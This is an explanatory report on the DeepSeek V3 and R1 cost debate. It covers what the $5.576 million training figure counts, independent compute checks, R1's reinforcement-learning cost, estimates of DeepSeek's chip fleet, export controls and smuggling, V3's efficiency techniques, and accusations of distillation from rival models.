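# The DeepSeek V3 and R1 debate over efficiency gains and compute

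## What DeepSeek released and what the $5.6 million figure counts

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. On December 26, 2024, it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering and scored about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. A week later, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value in one day. Many people had concluded that clever engineering could replace large stocks of chips. Others replied that the figure covered a single training run, that the saving followed a known trend, and that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. Much of the disagreement came from confusion over what the $5.576 million covered.

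### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and how to count them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training gradually adjusts. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and learns to predict the next token. A model's training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it.

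DeepSeek stated its costs in GPU hours rather than operations. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A chip spends part of every hour waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so two companies may pay for very different numbers of hours to perform the same number of operations.

Pre-training is followed by smaller stages, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced good answers. DeepSeek made R1 by applying a great deal of RL to V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes starting from V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3, and having it write 16 answers to each question. A program checked mathematics answers against a known result and code against a set of tests. Training then made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of its group of 16 and less likely if it scored below. The share of problems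 that the model solved on its first try in a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1 has the same architecture as V3 and includes all of V3's pre-training, so its cost depends on whether V3's is counted. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and thought that producing R1 from it had probably been very cheap. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's later disclosures support his view of the cost.

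### From GPU hours to $5.576 million

The figure comes from a short table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU hours, per trillion tokens, for a total of 2.664 million GPU hours on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then used 119,000 GPU hours to extend the length of text the model can handle at once, and 5,000 for post-training.

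| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reports the GPU hours it used and converts them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, so the $5.6 million is not necessarily a sum that anyone paid. The same run would come to about $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and about $8.4 million at $3. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap that startled people. Meta used 30.8 million GPU hours, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3 405B, the strongest open model before V3.

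The table covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek said so in the same paragraph as the total, which it described as "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to see how much that component contributes.) The table also omits salaries, buildings and the purchase of the chips.

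The $5.576 million excludes substantial experiments that preceded the full training run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, explains that the company tried each new technique on small models, then briefly at large scale, before combining them all in one full run. For instance, it tested 8-bit arithmetic on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before adopting it.

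In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI guessed that pre-training experiments for V3 had taken two to four times the reported compute. His own team had fine-tuned about a thousand models to settle the recipe for Tülu 3, and DeepSeek's method of counting would include only the last one. Lambert also noted that V3's post-training used text generated by an earlier reasoning model in the R1 series, and that V3's cost table leaves out the cost of that model.

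Better evidence came a year later, when two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what these companies had spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, the estimate was 9.6%. The error bars are wide, and the ratios cover everything a company worked on over a year, so they can't be used to calculate V3's development cost from the price of its final run. But they make it very likely that developing a model costs several times as much as its final run, at small companies as well as large ones.

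### How the exclusion got lost

DeepSeek's caveat was easy to miss. The abstract of the V3 report gives the GPU hours for the model's "full training" without the caveat, which appears several pages later. Lambert's article also omitted it at first, and Lambert added it after a reader pointed it out.

Analysts then criticized the omission as though DeepSeek had hidden it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments, algorithms and data. This is a fair criticism of how people were using the number, but it is less fair to DeepSeek, which had itself given nearly the same list of exclusions.

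Another mistake was to attribute V3's $5.6 million figure to R1. This made for a better story because R1 had set off the market's reaction. More than a year later, a personal web page by manishklach (2026) still gave R1's training cost as "under $6 million".

### Checking the figure from outside

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had lied. Interconnects observed that a Chinese company under American chip restrictions has a strong incentive to advertise that it does more with less. In January 2025, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, tested the claim with arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

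The test rests on a rule of thumb. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. Hence:

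6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Erdil assumed that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, and V3 needed 23% of that total.

If DeepSeek had reported far too few hours, this percentage would have been suspiciously high, because the same work would have been done in less chip time. At 100%, which no one gets near, the run would have taken about 610,000 GPU hours, and DeepSeek reported more than four times that. Erdil thought 23% was unimpressive and wrote that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. The main reason is that chips training a mixture-of-experts model have to keep sending data to one another. The accusation looks even weaker when the calculation is done in reverse. For pre-training on the stated data to have cost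 $53 million, DeepSeek's engineers would have had to run their chips at a little over 2% of capacity, even though they had written unusually good software for keeping chips busy.

In the later paper, Zhao and colleagues measured V3's training speed on 2,048 chips while comparing two ways of wiring the network, and got 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on a trillion tokens takes 3.67 days and 180,000 GPU hours, which matches the V3 report. They also put the work at about 250 billion operations per token, which comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole run, slightly more than Erdil's total.

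Erdil wrongly assumed that DeepSeek had the slower, plug-in version of the H800, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe the faster SXM version. They report using 38.94% of the chips' capacity in 16-bit arithmetic. Capacity in 8-bit arithmetic is twice as high, so the figure comparable to Erdil's 23% is about 19%. This lower percentage does not make under-reporting more plausible, because it means that the reported hours were more than enough for the job.

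These numbers all come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. Outsiders can verify the model's size, because DeepSeek published the weights and Erdil could count the parameters from the configuration file. Amodei, who took the $6 million at face value, noted that the number of training tokens can't be verified in the same way. If V3 had been trained on twice as much text, its compute would double, and at the same efficiency its cost would also double, to roughly $11 million. That would embarrass DeepSeek but wouldn't support the theory that it secretly spent a fortune. A tenfold understatement would require about 150 trillion tokens, while the reported 14.8 trillion is in line with other models of V3's scale.

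Another reason for doubt was that V3 seemed too good for its compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train and did clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, since the Llama model lacked many of V3's newer design features. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### What R1 added to the bill

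DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model, so outsiders had to guess for eight months. Erdil began by estimating the cost of R1-Zero, the experimental model that came out of the first long stretch of RL. From the charts in DeepSeek's paper, he read about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. The paper didn't give the batch size, so he used the one from an earlier DeepSeek project, which had 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. This came to around 2 trillion generated tokens. He counted 8 operations per active parameter, because V3's attention mechanism makes generating text take more compute than usual. The total was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training. R1 needed a second round of RL, which might have doubled the cost, but the true batch size might have been half as large, which would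 have halved it. Erdil kept his estimate at $1 million and thought it equally likely to be too high or too low.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with details of the training runs in a supplement. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that R1-Zero trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours, and that R1 trained on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU hours. Creating data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU hours. The total is 147,000 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU hour.

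Erdil's total was thus about three times too high. That is decent for a guess made from charts, but it was partly luck, because he overestimated both the number of answers and how busy the chips were, and the two errors largely cancelled. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, where he had assumed 65,536. Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5 million answers, a hundredth of the number in his estimate. Since R1-Zero's cost was only about three times lower than he estimated, the chips must have been far less busy than in pre-training. With Erdil's own answer length and operation count, they ran at roughly 1% of capacity, or a few percent allowing for the longer answers late in training. He had considered 5% unrealistically low. RL spends most of its time generating text token by token, which uses chips poorly, and Denain and Wu later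 allowed for this by assuming 1% to 10% for RL in their simulation.

Press coverage of the $294,000 figure repeated January's confusion on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the sum was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading gave $300,000 as the cost of the whole model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure excluded V3. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* described the costs as "once again significantly lower than previous estimates", as if the new number had replaced the old one. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the figure with Amodei's projection that a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion to build, although the $294,000 covers only one late stage of training.

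Other reports got the details wrong. A Reuters story carried by CTV News said R1 trained for "a total of 80 hours" on 512 chips, which would cost $82,000, not the $294,000 given in the same story. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gave the number of chips as 648, a misreading of "64*8" (64 times 8) in the supplement. Running 648 chips for 198 hours would total 128,000 GPU hours, but the cost table lists 101,000.

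Adding R1's $294,000 to V3's $5.576 million gives $5.87 million to go from the start of pre-training to the finished reasoning model. People who said R1 cost "under $6 million" were therefore close to right, though mostly by coincidence. The sum covers only the runs that led to released models and the data for them. Before scaling up, DeepSeek tried its RL methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and it has not disclosed the GPU hours or cost of that work.

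## How many chips DeepSeek had and what it spent in total

DeepSeek has not published a full count of its chips, so outsiders have had to estimate how many it owned and what it spent beyond V3's final training run. The best-known estimate is from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published on January 31, 2025 by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number.

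### The SemiAnalysis estimate

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before American export restrictions began, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. According to Patel and colleagues, the two companies still shared their chips in early 2025 and used them for trading, research, training and answering users' questions. So DeepSeek could draw on 50,000 chips, but its researchers had to share them with these other uses.

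Patel and colleagues put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. More cautiously, they said they were confident that hardware spending had been "well higher than $500M" over the company's history.

These sums don't contradict V3's $5.576 million, because servers last for years and serve many projects. If DeepSeek could have spread the V3 run over 50,000 H800s without losing efficiency, it would have finished in 56 hours. Experiments take up much of the servers' remaining time. Patel and colleagues give the example of multi-head latent attention, which took a team several months to develop and reduces the memory V3 needs to generate text.

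### H100, H800 and H20

Hopper chips differ in what they can do and in whether Nvidia could legally sell them to China. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which matters when thousands of them train one model. The H20 is worse for training but good at generating text, because it has more and faster memory than the H100.

| Chip | Compared with the H100 | Sale to China as of January 2025 | Number in the estimate |
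|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | | Banned since its release | About 10,000 |
| H800 | Same computing power, slower links between chips | Allowed at first, banned in October 2023 | About 10,000 |
| H20 | Weaker for training, more and faster memory | Allowed | Not stated |

The stated numbers account for only 20,000 of the 50,000 chips. The other 30,000 would have to be H20s, but Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek had "orders for many more" of those, so the total may include chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered. If the fleet was 20,000 chips, the V3 run used about 10% of it. The same ambiguity may explain why one spending figure is $1.6 billion and the other is above $500 million. At $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips, each chip and its share of a server cost $32,000 on average, so 20,000 would cost $640 million.

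### How far to trust the 50,000

SemiAnalysis took the estimate from its Accelerator Model, a product it sells to subscribers, and the article doesn't explain how the firm counted the chips. Amodei's essay adds no independent support, because he was repeating SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 and wrote that "we can't be certain it is true". He also corrected his earlier statement in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s.

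DeepSeek's own documents establish only a minimum number of chips. The V3 and R1 papers describe work on H800s and A100s. In March 2025 DeepSeek published an overview of the system that serves its models, which had used an average of 1,814 H800s over one day and 2,224 at the peak. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek's job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of chips. All of this is compatible with a total of either 20,000 or 50,000 chips.

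The 10,000 H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate. The H100 had never been legal to sell to China, so Amodei reasoned that any DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, but Nvidia called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant". Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but the SemiAnalysis article offers no specific evidence for the H100s.

More useful evidence came in July 2026, when a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spread online. The Chinese business site Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) summarizes him as saying that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 "H" chips, an order of magnitude less than the American leaders had. Huxiu warned that software had transcribed the recording, that the numbers might be wrong, and that DeepSeek had not confirmed the text.

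The transcript is still probably genuine. A Chinese financial newspaper reported that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for it (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). DeepSeek also suspended a funding round after the remarks went viral (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*), which would be a strange thing to do if the transcript were forged.

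Liang's figure of 20,000 doesn't quite refute the SemiAnalysis estimate. He was counting equivalents, and 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and a large number of much weaker H20s might come to only somewhat more than 20,000. But he was speaking sixteen months later, and DeepSeek had presumably not got rid of chips in the meantime, so it is hard to believe that the company had the equivalent of 50,000 H100s in January 2025.

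### Comparing DeepSeek's spending with that of other labs

Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's fleet was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had, and concluded that its total spending was "not vastly different". His example of an American fleet was Colossus, a single xAI cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a better basis for comparison. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024, which is almost eight times DeepSeek's fleet if each of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips counts as a full H100, and about 19 times if DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000.

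If DeepSeek's servers last four years, the SemiAnalysis figures imply spending of roughly $640 million a year, including whatever High-Flyer used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving its models, which together is more than ten times as much.

The popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions compares the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with other companies' whole budgets. Amodei offered a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model roughly on par with V3, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its $5 billion on the final training runs of released models.

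That OpenAI estimate is rough. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Most of the uncertainty about the final runs concerns GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. These ranges allow a cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion.

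Totals are firmer for two other Chinese companies. Denain and Wu found in stock-market filings that MiniMax had spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million. The share that went to final training runs is less certain. MiniMax's share is 22.6%, but it falls to about 12% without Hailuo, its family of video models. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others what works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't.

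DeepSeek probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Renting 20,000 chips for a year at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 an hour per chip would cost $350 million, which is between the two filings and the SemiAnalysis estimate. That is about sixty times the cost of the V3 run but a small fraction of what OpenAI spent.

### Amodei's argument for export controls

Amodei used DeepSeek's chip count to defend American limits on chip sales to China, which he had wanted to tighten even before R1 came out. He argued that AI companies reinvest what they save through efficiency in training better models, so cheaper training would not reduce the number of chips needed to compete at the frontier. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

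He wrote that American companies would certainly have the chips by then, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from having them too. If the controls worked, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful systems, at least for a while, and they might use them to build better ones and make their lead last. If the controls failed, China would also have such systems and might put more of its resources into military uses.

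Amodei argued that the export controls had not failed just because DeepSeek built an excellent model while they were in force. He said DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than American companies, so its success was little evidence of what a lab could do in a real shortage. Nor did it show that smuggling would always defeat the controls, which were never designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. A buyer might hide $1 billion of purchases, but hiding $10 billion is hard, and a million chips are physically difficult to smuggle. He also took DeepSeek's mix of chips as evidence that the controls were working, since without them it would probably have had only H100s.

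If DeepSeek had closer to a twentieth of OpenAI's compute than a third, it was short of chips when it built V3, which makes V3 better evidence of what good engineering can do under scarcity. It would still be unclear how much of the shortage was due to export controls and how much to the budget of DeepSeek's hedge fund backer.

### Whether controls spur efficiency or fail to bind

Critics of the controls can argue that scarcity makes Chinese engineers better at saving compute, a skill they keep afterwards. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, doesn't go that far, but suggests that controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models rather than whether they can build them.

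His best example comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Each chip had less memory than an H800, so Meituan's engineers designed the model and the cluster around that limit. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3, and judges Meituan's account technically feasible. LongCat still performs well below the leading models.

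Liang's remarks to investors support the critics on one point. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the transcript, quotes him as saying that research on step-by-step reasoning needs ideas and very few chips. But he agreed with Amodei on the larger question of how much compute matters. According to Huxiu's summary, he named compute as the main gap between Chinese and American AI companies and traced even the gap in talent to it, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. He also said that a lack of compute had so far kept DeepSeek from reaching the limits of what larger models could do.

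A forum post on Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised the separate problem that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. Denying it the chips to train them would then achieve little. But the post also acknowledged that China might lack the chips to run the stolen models on a large scale, so the controls could still have some effect.

### The forecasts against the evidence of late 2026

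Amodei was right about American companies. Epoch AI puts OpenAI alone at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. He was also right to expect the gap between American and Chinese clusters to widen. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and worked out which chips Huawei was selling when each building opened. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

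Chinese factories won't close that gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States allowed the sale of three million Nvidia H200s to China, they would give the country more computing power than it could manufacture for itself until 2028 or 2029.

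DeepSeek has nevertheless begun to rely on Huawei. In the transcript, Liang spoke of an allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users, but he estimates eight or ten to one for training a frontier model. The 16,000 chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's users and handle much of the work that follows pre-training, but there is no good evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 model on them.

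By December 2026, DeepSeek was regularly using the Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek saying that they already carried substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei hardware by 2027 or 2028 because it "cannot buy the compute it needs".

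Amodei's claims about smuggling have held up worst. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Epoch AI associates 1.9 gigawatts with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate again comes from SemiAnalysis's private data, but this time the firm also cited public evidence. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where goods were made, and China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Some of these are ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price only AI servers reach.

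Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, just above the $10 billion that Amodei thought would be hard to hide. It was hard to hide in a sense, since it shows up in China's own customs statistics, but the chips still arrived.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power available to them this way at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s by Cottier and Bye's conversion. Adding the smuggled and rented chips gives roughly three million. This total is crude and may count some chips twice, but it suggests China did get millions of chips, spread across many companies and mostly made by Nvidia.

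Amodei had written about *well-enforced* controls, so he could reply that the United States had never tried his policy, though it may be trying it now. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs as training data.

So far, China's shortage of compute has not led to a similarly large gap between publicly available models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score as each new open-weight model. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November 2026, and 93 days behind the frontier on December 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months,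 based on the length of tasks models can complete.

Labs that are behind also get help that doesn't depend on their own chips. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. Both measures also exclude anything American labs have built but not released. Liang thought the gap was larger, and told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States.

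## How V3 saved compute and whether the saving was on trend

V3's final training run was cheap for such a good model, whatever DeepSeek spent on chips and research overall. DeepSeek kept the cost of the run down by designing V3 to need few operations per token and by writing software that wasted less of each GPU hour.

### Mixture of experts

V3 passes each token through a stack of 61 layers. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all the parameters in every layer. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the part that normally holds most of the parameters with 257 small networks called experts. One shared expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. It adds up the outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. A token therefore uses only 37 billion of V3's 671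 billion parameters, or 5.5%.

Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense model Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. The roughly tenfold gap between V3 and Llama is larger than the saving from mixture of experts alone, because a well-made dense model could match V3 with far fewer parameters than Llama has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reviewed earlier estimates and put the gain from mixture of experts at about 2x.

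The design works badly if the layers keep choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others wait. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After each training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underused ones by the same amount. The weights on the experts' outputs still come from the original scores, without the bias.

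The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two methods on a model with 229 billion parameters. With the bias instead of the penalty, the score on grade-school mathematics rose from 70.7% to 74.5% and the score on a coding test rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, but a general knowledge score fell by about a point.

### 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication

DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications, which an H800 can in theory process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit the available range. One unusually large number can then push the small ones in its group toward zero. DeepSeek limited this error by using small groups of 128 numbers for the data flowing through the model and 128-by-128 blocks for the parameters.

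The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore had its software move each running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring of experts, at higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

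DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to the chips with its experts and back. Communication took about as long as computation, so chips that did the two one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, ran one batch of text forward through the model while another was on the return pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. While a chip computed for one batch, it exchanged data for the other. The software also sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. DeepSeek reports that this allowed nearly all communication to happen during computation, which could have cut the GPU hours by up to half.

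8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe made V3 cheaper to train, but they didn't reduce the number of operations, so they don't affect comparisons of training compute in FLOP.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a model generates text, it consults stored data about every earlier token, called the key-value cache. The data consist of keys, which help the model find relevant earlier tokens, and values, which hold the information it takes from them. Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads working in parallel, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing all of them at two bytes per number would take about 4 megabytes per token:

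128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 4,000,000 bytes

Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed list of 512 numbers per layer, from which the model can recover the keys and values of all 128 heads, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position:

(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

V3's cache is 57 times smaller than it would otherwise be. Its advantage over competing models was less than that, because other developers had already shrunk their caches by letting several attention heads share keys and values. Zhao and colleagues give 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Qwen 72B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache takes about 9 gigabytes and Llama's about 66.

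Latent attention mainly cuts the cost of running the model. In pre-training, a model processes all the tokens of a text at once and doesn't need a cache. In generation, the chip must read the whole cache for every new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Latent attention therefore did little to lower V3's $5.576 million training cost, but it probably helped more with R1, because RL consists largely of generating answers.

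Amodei named the handling of the cache and the extended use of mixture of experts as V3's most innovative features. DeepSeek had published both in May 2024 with V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active. V3's main additions were DualPipe, the large-scale use of the bias method, and 8-bit training, which no one had shown to work on such a large model. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one, an idea it adapted from other researchers. Much of V3's design was therefore public more than half a year before Nvidia's shares fell.

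### Whether V3 learned from rivals' models

Some of the saving may have come from other companies' work through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold saving only if one leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If V3 learned from OpenAI's models in this way, DeepSeek's GPU hours would still be correct, but they would understate the compute needed to build such a model independently.

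In January 2025, news reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Scientific American*. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books for V3-Base and had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI. The company acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

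Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* raised the possibility that such text had made V3-Base a better starting point for R1. But any company that trained on the web in 2024 would have picked up some of that text, so its presence doesn't explain why V3 was cheaper than its contemporaries. Deliberate distillation would explain the difference, and outsiders can't rule it out because DeepSeek hasn't published its training data.

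The accusations became more specific in 2026. On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, report that OpenAI claimed accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through third parties. The Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) says the aim was to train the next generation of R1. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes a similar campaign against Anthropic's Claude, in which DeepSeek effectively used Claude to grade answers during RL.

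These statements come from DeepSeek's competitors and mostly concern models later than V3. They make DeepSeek's denials harder to trust, but they are not evidence about V3's pre-training. In testimony to the same committee, Mahmood treated it as settled that DeepSeek had made R1 by distillation, and cited a paper in which the company described using external data. External data need not come from a rival's model, so the paper adds little evidence of distillation. Amodei took no position on distillation and assumed that DeepSeek had trained V3 as it said.

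### Amodei's calculation

Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what one should have expected. He wrote that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", innovations that cut the compute needed for a given result. With a 2x multiplier, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. Most multipliers are around 1.2x, some are around 2x, and a few are around 10x. In 2020 his team estimated the combined effect at 1.68x a year. In January 2025 he guessed it was about 4x a year.

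He applied this rate to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which he described as about a year old, and concluded that a model three to four times cheaper was to be expected. He allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker than those models, which he considered generous to DeepSeek, and concluded that a saving of about 8x would be normal.

Anthropic has not published an exact cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Amodei's "few tens of millions" meant $20 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 times as much as V3. At $30 million the ratio is 5.4, and at $40 million it is 7.2. All three are below the ratio of 8 that he considered on trend, which is why he called DeepSeek "on-trend at best and probably not even that". As the head of a competing company, he had an interest in making V3 look ordinary, and no one outside Anthropic can check his figure for Sonnet.

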